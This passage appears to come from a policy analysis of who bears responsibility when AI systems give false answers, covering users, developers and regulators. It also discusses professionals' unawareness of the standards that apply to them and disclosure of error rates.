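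Under the inherent-limit view, users and deployers carry the largest burden because they have to assume that any answer could be false. If developers' choices are to blame, users have little to do, but regulators have a hard job because outsiders rarely see why a company released one version and not another. The evaluation and accountability view divides the work among the most people. This is realistic about how many people have to act, but it also lets each of them wait for someone else to act first.

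New rules may also fail to reach the people who build the systems. In Nguyen and colleagues' interviews, 20 passages described professionals who didn't know about, or had no contact with, the standards that applied to them. None of the 15 academic papers mentioned this problem. A regulator that writes a better standard may therefore have to train engineers as well.

Most of the demands on developers are compatible, and some take little effort to meet. For example, Google could have met one by publishing the share of wrong answers next to the 72.1% in its Gemini 3 announcement.
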